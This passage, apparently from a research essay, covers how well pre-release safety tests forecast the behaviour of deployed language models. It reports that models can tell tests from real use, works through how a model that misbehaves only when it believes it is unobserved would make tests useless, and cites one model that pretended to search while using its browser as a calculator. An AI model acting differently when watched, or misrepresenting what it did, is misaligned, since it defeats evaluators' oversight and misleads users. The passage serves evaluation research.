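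Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the 90,000 questions came from the same source as the 900. The method relies on real use resembling a larger version of the test, but a system that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. Its informedness (the first rate minus the second) was therefore at least 0.93.

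If a model acted on such knowledge, the tests would be almost useless as forecasts. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it told the two apart as accurately as GPT-5.2, it would misbehave on average about 0.1 times in 1,000 tests and about 9.5 times in 1,000 real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests. This resembles Duclaux and colleagues' case of deviations that a tester can't detect, except that here the difference could arise without anyone planning it.

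A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. In its 2026 system card on the abilities and risks of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic was more cautious about Claude Haiku 4.5, withholding the full results of three extreme scenarios because the model often wrote that it was being tested, which meant its behaviour might not be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

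*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so unprompted. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests in 41.1 per cent of samples when it reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Developers also revise their forecasts after unexpected behaviour. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

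Making the tests more like real use can improve the forecast. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with those after release. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

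The forecasts covered several models in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. For the types that OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those tests.

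Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster could achieve a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, so a fairer comparison is with the assumption that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error in 8 of those 11 categories.

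The simulation's largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

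Systems that edit files and use other software are harder to simulate because their next action depends on how that software responds. The researchers had another language model imitate the responses, and had a separate model try to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated sessions. At first, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code, past responses and read-only versions of online services.

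Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss rare events. If a serious failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Conversations with earlier models also contain few requests that rely on abilities only the new model has, so they reveal least about those abilities.
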